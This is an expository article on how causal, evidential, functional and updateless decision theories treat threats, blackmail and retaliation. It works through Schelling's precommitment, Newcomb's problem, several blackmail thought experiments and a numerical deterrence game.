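# Threats, Retaliation and Revenge in Functional and Updateless Decision Theory

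## Why is revenge a puzzle for theories of rational choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its values (what it wants) and its beliefs. The agent may be a person, a state or a computer program. A utility function represents the agent's values by assigning a number to every possible outcome. A particular decision theory is a procedure for choosing based on those numbers and the agent's beliefs.

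Retaliation, which is harming someone in response to what they did, fits badly into most procedures for rational choice. It usually leaves the retaliator worse off and undoes none of the harm, so an agent who considers only what can still happen has no reason to retaliate. But an agent with a reputation for retaliating may avoid being attacked. Causal decision theory, the standard theory, evaluates each act by what it will cause, so it tends to recommend against retaliating once the attack is over. Two newer theories, updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, evaluate the rule or procedure that produces the act, and under some conditions they recommend retaliating. Whether this is a merit or a flaw of the newer theories is disputed.

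### A game of attack and retaliation

The smallest example has two players and two moves. First an attacker decides whether to attack. If he does, the defender sees the attack and decides whether to retaliate. Each knows the other's preferences, they meet only once, and nobody else is watching.

| What happens | Defender's payoff | Attacker's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | Second |
| Attack, no retaliation | −100 | Best |
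| Attack, then retaliation | −120 | Worst |

The attack costs the defender 100, and striking back costs her 20 more.

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They work out the last move first, then take that answer as given when they work out the move before it. The defender moves last. By then the attack has happened, so she can no longer get 0 and must choose between −100 for letting it pass and −120 for retaliating. She prefers −100, so she doesn't retaliate. The attacker can work this out too, so he knows he is choosing between an unanswered attack and no attack. He prefers the first, so he attacks, and the defender ends up with −100. She would have been better off if he had believed that she would retaliate, even though she would not want to once he had attacked.

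It matters that they meet only once. If other attackers were going to hear of her response, giving up 20 to retaliate might deter future attacks, and any theory could approve of it. The hard case is retaliation that follows a prior policy but brings the retaliator no further benefit. This is called committed revenge, and it need not be motivated by anger.

The same game looks different if both players choose complete plans in advance. The defender can plan to retaliate if attacked or to let the attack pass, and the attacker can plan to attack or to stay away. The game then has two Nash equilibria, which are pairs of plans in which neither player could do better by changing only his or her own plan. In one, the attacker attacks and the defender lets it pass. In the other, the defender plans to retaliate and the attacker stays away. The defender has no reason to change her plan in the second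 equilibrium, because she never has to retaliate and no other plan would give her more than 0. Backward induction still rules this equilibrium out, because she would not want to retaliate if she were attacked.

Which of the two answers one gets depends on whether one compares whole plans or single moves. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, points out that reducing a game to a table of plans, as John von Neumann did, tends to obscure questions of timing and information. He credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing game theorists how much those questions matter. Solution concepts that deal properly with sequential moves came only after Schelling's work.

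### Schelling's answer: tie your own hands

A threat, in the sense that matters here, is a declared or understood policy of harming someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would also hurt the person making the threat. If I tell you that I will fight when attacked, and fighting would in fact be my best response, I am only informing you of my incentives. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that someone who makes a threat of the first kind has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after it, yet may have a strong incentive to bind himself to do so. If the threat succeeds, he doesn't have to carry it out, and the more certain it looks that he would, the less likely he is to have to.

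Thomas Schelling described a paradox in which "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. He can then show the seller the bet, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

A precommitment is a step taken in advance that binds the agent to a later act, and one would protect the defender here. Suppose that before the attacker moves, she signs a contract under which she forfeits 30 to a third party if she ever fails to retaliate against an attack. After an attack she would have to choose between −120 for retaliating and −130 for doing nothing, so she would retaliate. The attacker reads the contract and stays away, so the defender gets 0 and forfeits nothing. Any penalty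 above 20 would also work.

This arrangement has a flaw, which Schelling noticed in the house example: the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. In the deterrence game, the defender herself would want to renegotiate. Once the attack has happened, the third party receives nothing if she retaliates, so he should be willing to cancel the contract for a payment of 10. She should be willing to pay it, since −110 is better than −120. An attacker who foresees this deal attacks. So the contract protects her only if the third party is hard to reach, or if he makes his living from a reputation for never renegotiating (a possibility Schelling also considered).

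Schelling listed other ways to commit to a threat. One can hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat, or post a small force of troops who could not escape, so that a full response becomes hard to avoid. One can also feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to oneself, though Schelling remarked that this is probably easiest for people who really are revengeful. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the award he shared with Robert Aumann, he showed that being able to retaliate can be worth more than being able to fend off an attacker. The defender in the game cannot resist at all, yet a believable disposition to retaliate is still worth 100 to her.

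On Schelling's account, it is rational to bind oneself, and what happens afterwards raises no special difficulty. Either the contract has changed the payoffs so that retaliating is now the better option, or the defender no longer has a choice. The philosophical problem is whether a defender who has no contract and no troops, but knows that it would have been good to have them, should act as though she did.

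### Newcomb's problem and four theories

The question matters most when the attacker can tell what sort of agent he is facing, perhaps because he is a good judge of character or has worked through the defender's reasoning step by step. In this field, a predictor is anyone who acts on a forecast of what the agent would do. Decision theorists study predictors using Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

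An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take only B. The predictor has gone, and the contents of the boxes are fixed.

Four theories give the agent advice, for these reasons:

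- Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should take the act that causes the best expected outcome, given what one now knows. The agent takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in B, and A contains a free $1,000.
- Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should take the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. The agent takes only B, because learning that she had left A behind would be excellent news about what the predictor put in B.
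- Functional decision theory (FDT) holds that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision function wherever anyone computes or predicts it. The agent takes only B, because the predictor worked out what that function would output, and the forecast goes with the output.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT) holds that one should follow the policy that looked best before one's observations, and keep to it after them. The agent takes only B, because before the game began a policy of taking one box promised far more money than a policy of taking two.

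If B has a 99% chance of being full when an agent takes only that box, the expected value of doing so is $990,000. If B has a 1% chance of being full when the agent takes both boxes, the expected value of taking both is $11,000. A causal decision theorist instead uses the same probability, *p*, for both choices. Taking only B is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Agents who reason this way take both boxes and usually find B empty.

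The theories disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect. With these amounts, letting the chance that the opaque box is full vary with the choice favours taking one box once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) stress in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that such problems arise whenever other parties know something about how an agent decides and act on what they expect it to do.

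FDT got its name and its standard exposition from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the safety of AI. They set out CDT, EDT and FDT as three readings of one instruction. For each available act, take every outcome, multiply its utility by the probability that it would follow if one took the act, and add up the results; then choose the act with the highest total. The disagreement is about the words "would follow if". Write *V* for utility, *x* for what the agent has observed and *a* for an act. The three theories then choose the *a* that maximises, respectively:

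- EDT: E[*V* | Act = *a*, Observation = *x*]
- CDT: E[*V* | do(Act = *a*), Observation = *x*]
- FDT: E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

The first line is an ordinary conditional expectation, which is how well off one should expect to be after learning that one had done *a*. The "do" in the second line comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting one variable in a causal diagram by hand and letting the change affect only what is downstream. The prediction does not change, because it is not downstream of the act. Both stem from how the agent was already disposed to choose. In the third line, the agent instead sets the output of her own decision procedure when it runs on *P*, her probabilities, and *G*, a diagram of what depends on what. Her act depends on that output, and in Newcomb's problem the prediction does too.

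FDT and EDT agree about Newcomb's problem. The usual example of where they differ is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Not smoking would be good news about one's health, so a simple version of EDT recommends against smoking, which means giving up a pleasure for no medical benefit. CDT and FDT recommend smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is badly confused, because it requires agents who do not know their own desires, and they keep it mainly for its place in the history of the subject. The case shows that FDT needs some way to distinguish a predictor from a lesion.

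### Two calculators

The distinction rests on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, the relation between two events that both depend on the output of the same function. In their example, someone types 6288 + 1048 into each of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, and no signal passes between them, but if the first shows 7336, the second almost certainly does too. Either calculator could be faulty, so the dependence can be weaker or stronger, but to the extent that both work properly, they must show the same result because the sum has only one correct answer.

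Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. A coincidence involves no subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

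A choice and an accurate prediction of it are like the displays of two calculators doing the same sum. The predictor has a model of the agent, perhaps a simulation or just a good set of notes, and the model reaches an answer through something like the agent's own reasoning. So when an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it. She doesn't suppose that her choice affects the past. She thinks it makes no sense to imagine one calculator giving a different answer while the other, working equally well, still shows 7336.

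An attacker who has thought hard about what the defender would do is a predictor in this sense. He forecasts what her decision procedure would output given an attack, and her eventual response is that output. An important difference from Newcomb's problem, where the agent chooses before she knows what is in box B, is that the defender chooses after the attack, when she already knows that deterrence has failed.

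### What "updateless" means

On most accounts of rationality, an agent who observes something discards the possibilities it rules out, raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion, and chooses the best act by the revised probabilities. Updateless decision theory chooses without first revising the probabilities in this way. The theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post described the decision-maker as a computer program that knows its own source code. It did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as the *Timeline of decision theory* notes.

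The program, S, receives an input consisting of all its memories and sensory data and must return an output. Dai proposed that S should view the world as a larger program that calls S at various points, either directly or through something that gives the same answers, such as a predictor. S looks for all the places where its output on this input makes a difference and picks the output that makes the whole run of the larger program go best by its preferences. Even after receiving the input, S still counts branches in which the input never arrived if they contain a predictor who asked what S would have done with it.

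Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov had introduced on the forum a few months earlier. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and she is asking for the money.

In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is accurate, an agent who would pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent who would refuse has $100 either way, so paying is the better policy before the toss. The updateless agent pays after heads, but an agent who updates sees only a loss of $100, since the $10,000 is available only on tails. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of CDT and EDT are inconsistent over time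 here because they refuse after heads, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence. A policy is a rule for what to do in response to each possible observation, and a good policy will often prescribe different responses to different observations. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw a program states the probability that the next ball will be red. The program that scores best over all the possible orders states the share of red balls left in the urn, as an ordinary Bayesian would. But an updateless agent also continues to care about the branches that an observation has ruled out, when what she does in this branch affects what happens in those.

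FDT has the same feature in a different notation. In the three formulas above, CDT and EDT both contain the condition "Observation = *x*". In FDT, *x* is instead an input to the function, and it determines which output the agent is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Faced with two full boxes, agents who follow CDT or EDT take both. The EDT agent does so because she can already see the million, so leaving the $1,000 would give her no further evidence that B is full. The FDT agent takes only B, because she reasons that if her decision function output "both" on seeing full boxes, she would most likely never have seen them full.

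The deterrence game has the same structure as this transparent version. A defender who follows EDT does no better in it than one who follows CDT, because after the attack −120 is both a worse result to cause and worse news to receive. Only FDT and UDT, of the four theories, could recommend striking back, and whether they do depends on a calculation that includes the attacks that never happen.

### Choosing a policy and choosing an act

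The idea that an agent should evaluate her options from her standpoint before the observation is easily confused with the idea that she should evaluate complete policies, which cover every observation she might have made. Dai's first post contained only the first idea. In February 2010 he published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, which added the second.

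*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the two versions of UDT. In UDT1, the original, the program waits for its input X, computes the expected utility of returning each possible output Y to that input, and returns the best one. In UDT1.1, the program does the main calculation before any input arrives. It computes the expected utility of every function *f* from inputs to outputs that it might be implementing, and selects the best one, *f*\*. When it receives X, it returns *f*\*(X).

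Choosing a whole policy differs from choosing one response at a time when several responses have to fit together. Suppose that two copies of one agent, labelled 1 and 2, sit in separate rooms and both win a prize if they press different buttons. A copy that looks only for the best response to its own label can't find one, because neither button is better until the other copy's choice is settled. A copy that compares whole policies finds that "left for 1, right for 2" wins, as does the reverse. Both copies run the same program and break ties in the same way, so they choose the same policy and win the prize.

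The FDT paper is mostly written in terms of acts. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent compares policies, and that this matters in some problems with several agents, though in none that they discuss. The policy version is very close to UDT1.1, and they name Dai's work among its forerunners. In the deterrence game, the defender has only one observation to respond to, the attack, so her policy specifies only one response and the 2010 correction changes nothing. She differs from a follower of CDT because of the first of the two ideas, the refusal to update.

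### What would follow if a function had a different output

There is no agreed method for working out what follows from an impossible supposition. This leaves a gap in these theories, which their developers acknowledge. A decision function that outputs "one box" on a given input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. So when an FDT agent asks what would happen if her function returned "both boxes" on that input, she is supposing something impossible, which philosophers call a counterpossible.

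Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator that would make a logical statement true and adjust everything else to match, but they concede that it is unclear how to define one. As a working solution, they give the agent the diagram *G* with the logical connections already drawn in. They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if she used a *different* decision function, but this does not help, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem has forecast the function she actually has. She would still need to imagine that function behaving differently from how it does. They write that how to discover the right connections from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and point out that people cope quite well in practice when they notice that someone is trying to predict them.

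The gap extends beyond FDT. Dai's program relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" whose workings he left open, and Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning exists yet. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher outside the group, similarly complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute outcomes under a counterpossible supposition.

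Newcomb's problem stipulates that the forecast tracks the choice, but an attacker's decision may not track how the defender would respond. Suppose that one attacker has studied a defender and concluded that she would let an attack pass, while another is carrying out an order that he would have obeyed whatever she was like. In FDT's diagram of the first case, a line runs from her decision function to the attack. The second case has no such line, so an FDT defender compares −100 with −120 just as a CDT defender would. Many real attackers fall somewhere in between. They rely on a rough impression of how people like her tend to behave, and it is not obvious whether that impression depends on her decision function in the required sense or merely happens to agree with it. FDT does not settle this question, so she has to decide whether the line belongs in the diagram before she can use the theory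 to decide about revenge.

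## Why do FDT and UDT refuse to pay a blackmailer?

In the standard blackmail examples, the blackmailer acts on a prediction of how the victim would respond, so the attack depends on her decision function by stipulation. This makes blackmail an easier case than retaliation, though the two are similar. Once the threat is in motion, a victim who refuses to pay makes things worse for herself, as does a defender who strikes back. Anything the victim gains by refusing comes from what the blackmailer expected her to do.

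### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his victim, and he has written a program that would publish it on the internet, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours, and she receives a letter explaining this. The blackmailer wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he starts the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving the letter. His predictions about her are perfect. If the letter arrives, should she pay?

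The program commits the blackmailer to his threat, as Schelling's devices do for other threateners. Once he starts it, he has no decision left to make, so his target can't hope that he will back down.

An agent who follows CDT takes the letter as given, since nothing she does now can change whether the blackmailer started the program. Paying would lose her $1,000 and refusing would lose her $1,000,000, so she pays. An agent who follows EDT asks which act would be better news, given that she has the letter. News that she had paid would mean she was $1,000 poorer, while news that she had refused would mean the information was about to come out, so she pays too. The blackmailer can follow both arguments, so he knows that either agent is a safe target. Both agents would have been better off as people who refuse, and both would have paid in advance for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

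An agent who follows FDT has the same letter and the same beliefs about the program. She asks what her decision function should output on the input "letter received", and compares two hypotheticals:

- **The function outputs "pay".** The blackmailer forecasts this, so he starts the program. The letter arrives, she pays, and she loses $1,000.
- **The function outputs "refuse".** The blackmailer forecasts this, so he leaves the program alone. No letter arrives, and she loses nothing.

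Losing nothing is better, so she refuses.

The second hypothetical contains no letter, although she is holding one. She knows she has it, just as the FDT agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem sees the full boxes. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this is odd, because she evaluates refusal by imagining a situation in which nobody asks her for money and she refuses nothing. He recommends that defenders of the theory talk only about what would happen if FDT had the output "refuse", and not about what would happen if she *refused*.

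UDT reaches the same answer more directly. Before any letter arrives, the agent compares a policy of paying if she receives one, which costs her $1,000, with a policy of refusing, which costs nothing. She chooses to refuse and keeps to that policy if a letter comes. Soares and Fallenstein describe such an agent as acting as if she couldn't tell whether the letter was real or she was only part of the blackmailer's forecast. The blackmailer is forecasting how she would respond to a real letter, so her response must be the same in both cases.

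### How accurate must the blackmailer be?

If the blackmailer never errs, a policy of refusing is free, because someone who has it never receives a letter. It can cost her something only if he makes mistakes. Suppose that he always targets people who would pay, and that he sometimes misjudges a person who would refuse and targets her as well. Write *e* for the chance that this happens to a given refuser. Paying costs $1,000 for certain, and refusing costs $1,000,000 with probability *e*. The FDT agent therefore refuses when

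*e* × $1,000,000 < $1,000, which means *e* < 0.1%.

| Chance of a letter despite refusing | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from paying | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Indifferent |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a 0.09% chance of error gives an expected loss of $900. They then say that the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, which contradicts their own rule, since refusing would then cost her only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%.

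At an error rate of 0.09%, nine in every 10,000 refusers receive the letter. Each of them knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that paying $1,000 would save her $1,000,000, but she still refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they think it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who decides that way. Schwarz objects that once she has the letter, she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

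The threshold is the demand divided by the damage, so it varies widely between cases. In an earlier version of the example, from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher demands $100 million from an AI system that trades on the stock market, and threatens it with a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. If the damage is exactly $150 million, the AI should refuse as long as the researcher misjudges fewer than two-thirds of refusers. The threshold is much lower when the demand is small relative to the damage. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and thinks it would be insane not to pay. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only when fewer than one refuser in a million gets the letter, and otherwise pays.

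### XOR Blackmail: a demand that only EDT agents meet

FDT and CDT respond the same way to some demands of this kind, such as the one in XOR Blackmail. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if either the house is free of termites and she would pay, or it has termites and she would not (the "exclusive or", or XOR, of the name). In the letter, he explains all this and asks for the money.

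| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter knows that she is in one of the two cells with a letter. Paying would mean that she is in the top right and loses $1,000, while refusing would mean that she is in the bottom left and loses $1,000,000. Paying is better news, so she pays. Her mistake is to compare cells from different columns, because her choice can't change which column she is in. In the termite column, payers and refusers lose the same amount, and in the other column, payers lose $1,000 more.

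If *p* is the probability of termites, a policy of paying therefore costs *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 on average, and a policy of refusing costs *p* × $1,000,000. Refusing also costs less in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that argues for FDT against both older theories, although its calculation counts the $1,000 as lost even when no letter comes.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. The CDT agent reasons that paying would not cause the termites to go away, so she would lose $1,000 for nothing. The FDT agent reasons that a different output of her decision procedure would change the circumstances in which she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by imagining that each agent has termites, has received the letter and has refused. The CDT agent says that if she had paid, she would still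 have got the letter and would have lost the money as well, which would make the infallible predictor wrong. The FDT agent says that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter, but she would still have had termites.

A predictor can profit from EDT agents. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the problem, an AI trader thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. The predictor, a researcher, asks for $100 million on the same terms as the termite letter. A trader that follows EDT would pay, so the researcher can send his message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. The trader loses another $99.6 million on average, without changing the chance of a scandal.

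A common defence of EDT is that an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough will no longer treat her act as news about anything else. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this doesn't help here, because the EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge, unless she is already certain that she won't. The philosopher David Lewis had earlier accused EDT of "managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think he was right. But they don't think the case he relied on, Newcomb's problem, shows it, since FDT and some other theories agree with EDT there. XOR Blackmail looks like better evidence, because FDT and EDT disagree about it.

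Despite its name, XOR Blackmail involves no threat in the sense used here, because the letter-writer harms nobody and nothing he does affects whether there are termites. A CDT agent can therefore refuse to pay him and still pay in the Mechanical Blackmail, where her payment prevents the harm.

### Is there any need for precommitment?

Followers of CDT may reply to Mechanical Blackmail that a sensible agent would have precommitted to refusing before the blackmailer made his prediction. But precommitting takes foresight and often money, and Yudkowsky and Soares answer that FDT agents do not need to do it, because they always act as they would have precommitted to act. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to predictably behave as though one had.

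The same principle sometimes requires an agent to pay. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive. Agents who follow CDT or EDT see no reason to pay once they are safe, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them to die. They would gladly have signed a binding contract, but the FDT agent pays without one. The sums are the same as in the Mechanical Blackmail, $1,000 against the equivalent of $1,000,000, but the driver helps people who would pay, while the blackmailer harms them.

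According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent who has received a blackmail letter would not wish that she could switch to CDT, pay, and switch back. Switching in order to pay is still a way of paying, so a blackmailer who understood that her algorithm would do this would target her. She therefore considers the switch part of the hypothetical in which she loses $1,000.

An FDT agent doesn't need a precommitment to bind herself, but she still needs the other party to know how she makes decisions. A precommitment can serve both purposes, as when Schelling's house buyer bound himself with a bet and showed it to the seller. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer already knows how the agent decides because the problem makes him a perfect predictor. Against someone who predicted her less accurately, a public contract might still be worth paying for, whichever decision theory she followed.

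CDT agents also will not always bind themselves when they have the chance. Soares and Fallenstein show this with retro-blackmail. The trader and the virus are as before, except that the researcher has obtained the trader's *original* source code and bases his forecast on it. After he obtains the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the trader can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows this and takes it into account.

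A trader that follows CDT turns down the opportunity to bind itself. The researcher's forecast depends on what a copy of the trader, run from the original code, would do, and the trader's choice has no causal influence on that copy. If the copy would bind itself, the researcher will not release the virus whatever the trader does, so binding gains nothing. If the copy would not, the researcher will release it, and a trader that had bound itself would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a trader certain that the copy would stay unbound would pay $49 million to avoid the modification. The researcher foresees this reasoning and releases the virus.

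A CDT agent can't escape retro-blackmail by acting sooner. It will pay to bind itself if the researcher has yet to acquire the code he will study, because its choice can still influence what he finds. But retro-blackmail works from the code the agent started with, so by CDT's reasoning it is already too late at every moment of the agent's existence. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory to recognize that the copy faces the same decision as the agent and will come to the same conclusion. If the agent binds itself, so does the copy, and the researcher never releases the virus.

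Retro-blackmail also shows why UDT needs to do more than refuse to update. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that chooses policies before making observations and keeps to them. This agent refuses to pay in the ordinary virus case but pays in retro-blackmail, because it treats the copy's choice as causally separate from its own. To refuse there, an agent must also recognise subjunctive dependence.

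### Blackmailers who do not respond to the victim

All of these refusals, except those in XOR Blackmail, depend on the assumption that a refuser is much less likely than a payer to face the demand. The earlier threshold applies when payers always receive the letter. More generally, let *s* be the chance that a payer receives it and *r* the chance that a refuser does. With a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, the FDT agent refuses when *r* × $1,000,000 < *s* × $1,000, which means a refuser must be less than a thousandth as likely as a payer to get the letter. If the two are equally likely to get it, she pays, as a CDT agent would.

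A blackmailer's guesses can be right most of the time without giving an FDT agent a reason to refuse. *Cheating Death in Damascus* illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent also takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on what her algorithm outputs. Similarly, a blackmailer might write to everyone in a rich neighbourhood, including an FDT agent, because rich people nearly always pay. His forecast may be accurate, but he would have made the same one if her algorithm had output "refuse", so refusing gains her nothing.

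Even a few such blackmailers are enough to change her answer. Suppose she is sure to meet a blackmailer, one in 500 blackmailers targets people indiscriminately while the rest predict her response perfectly, and she cannot tell their letters apart. A policy of refusing then costs her $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying. She should therefore pay, even though 499 in 500 blackmailers would have left her alone if her policy were to refuse.

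The blackmailer in the Mechanical Blackmail problem is selective because a refusal hurts him too. He gains $1,000 from each victim who pays and loses $1,000,000 over each one who refuses, so he needs more than 99.9% of his letters to reach people who pay. A blackmailer with less to lose could be less selective, and the less selective he is, the weaker the victim's reason to refuse. If she could tell from a letter which sort of blackmailer had sent it, she could pay the indiscriminate ones and refuse the others. But then every blackmailer would have a reason to seem indiscriminate, or to become so by committing himself to go ahead with the blackmail whatever he predicts the victim will do.

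## Do FDT and UDT retaliate after deterrence has failed?

In the deterrence game, an attack costs the defender 100 and retaliating costs her another 20. Whether FDT and UDT tell her to retaliate depends on how much her policy changes the chance of an attack. Write *q*N for that chance if her policy is not to retaliate, and *q*R for the chance if it is. Without retaliation she loses *q*N × 100 on average, and with it she loses *q*R × 120. Retaliating is the better policy when

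*q*R × 120 < *q*N × 100.

Suppose that attackers strike half of the defenders who never retaliate and a tenth of those who always do. The expected loss is then 50 for never retaliating and 12 for always retaliating, so both theories recommend retaliating. If *q*N stays at 50%, they recommend against retaliating once *q*R passes 41.7%.

| Chance of attack on a retaliator | Expected loss, retaliating | Expected loss, never retaliating | FDT and UDT |
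|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | Retaliate |
| 10% | 12 | 50 | Retaliate |
| 40% | 48 | 50 | Retaliate |
| 41.7% | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | Let it pass |

Each attack the policy prevents saves her 100, and retaliating against each attack that comes anyway loses her another 20, so she benefits if the policy prevents more than one attack in six. Refusing to pay in Mechanical Blackmail has to work far more often, because a failed refusal loses a thousand times as much as paying. Likewise, if striking back lost her 900 instead of 20, the policy would have to prevent more than nine attacks in ten.

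Yudkowsky and Soares do not work through any case of retaliation, so the inequality and its numbers come from applying FDT's rule to this game. After an attack, the defender asks what her decision function should output on the input "attacked". Outputting "retaliate" gives a 10% chance of losing 120, while outputting "let it pass" gives a 50% chance of losing 100. She prefers the first, so she retaliates.

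### What the defender knows once the attack has come

A CDT defender in the same position does not retaliate. The attack has already happened, so she treats its probability as 1 whatever she does, and *q*N and *q*R no longer affect her decision. She compares −100 for not retaliating with −120 for retaliating. She would retaliate only if her payoffs were different, for instance if she valued revenge at more than 20.

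Comparing policies instead of acts would not help her if she still took the attack as given. Every policy would then start from a loss of 100, and retaliating would again come out 20 worse. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) warns more generally that choosing a policy while conditioning on one's observations will not have the desired effect. The paper describes FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. The defender needs both if the attacker made his forecast from old information about her, as in retro-blackmail.

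The attack also gives her evidence about what kind of attacker she faces. Suppose that 100 defenders never retaliate, 100 always do, and each would-be attacker either heeds a defender's policy or ignores it. Suppose also that 50 of the defenders who never retaliate are attacked, but only ten of those who always do. The difference is due to 40 attackers who heed the policy and stay away from retaliators. A retaliator who is attacked can therefore infer that her attacker ignores defenders' policies, and that hers had no chance of deterring him.

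She still retaliates, because she would have observed exactly the same thing if one of the other 40 had attacked. Unless something besides the attack distinguishes the two groups, her function can't output "retaliate" for the 40 and "let it pass" for the ten. If it output "let it pass" on "attacked", the 40 would attack too. The policy benefits her only by preventing attacks, so whenever she retaliates, it has already failed in that case. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar result in the Mechanical Blackmail, where an agent whose policy is to refuse still refuses after getting the letter.

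*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls FDT's ability to act as it would have precommitted to act "costless commitment", and adds that it works better the better the opponent can predict. In the deterrence game, better prediction widens the gap between *q*N and *q*R. But "costless" describes only making the commitment, since the ten retaliators who are attacked still lose 20 each by keeping it.

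### What proponents have written about punishing a cheat

In early online discussions, proponents of UDT considered a very similar game. A decides whether to cheat B for some gain, and B then decides whether to punish A, even though punishing him also hurts her. Before the game, B would like to commit to punishing, but after A has cheated she would rather not. The proponents attributed this inconsistency to B's updating, which leads her to treat the cheating as a fact that nothing can now change. They said explicitly that a UDT agent still punishes. If A can simulate B or predict her accurately, her decision to punish makes it more likely that A foresaw punishment, and so less likely that he cheated.

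They also stated an exception, which is that a UDT agent doesn't punish if the losses from punishing would make that policy worse overall. This is the retaliation inequality in words, though they gave no numbers.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, had more trouble with the game. A TDT agent pays the driver who rescues her from Parfit's desert, because even after reaching the city she can reason that if she did not pay, she would not have got the ride. B cannot reason this way after A cheats her. She believed that A would not cheat someone who punishes, and A has just shown her that she was wrong. Once she updates on that, she may have no motive to punish. FDT should not have this difficulty, since it doesn't update on the cheating, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not draw this conclusion about punishment.

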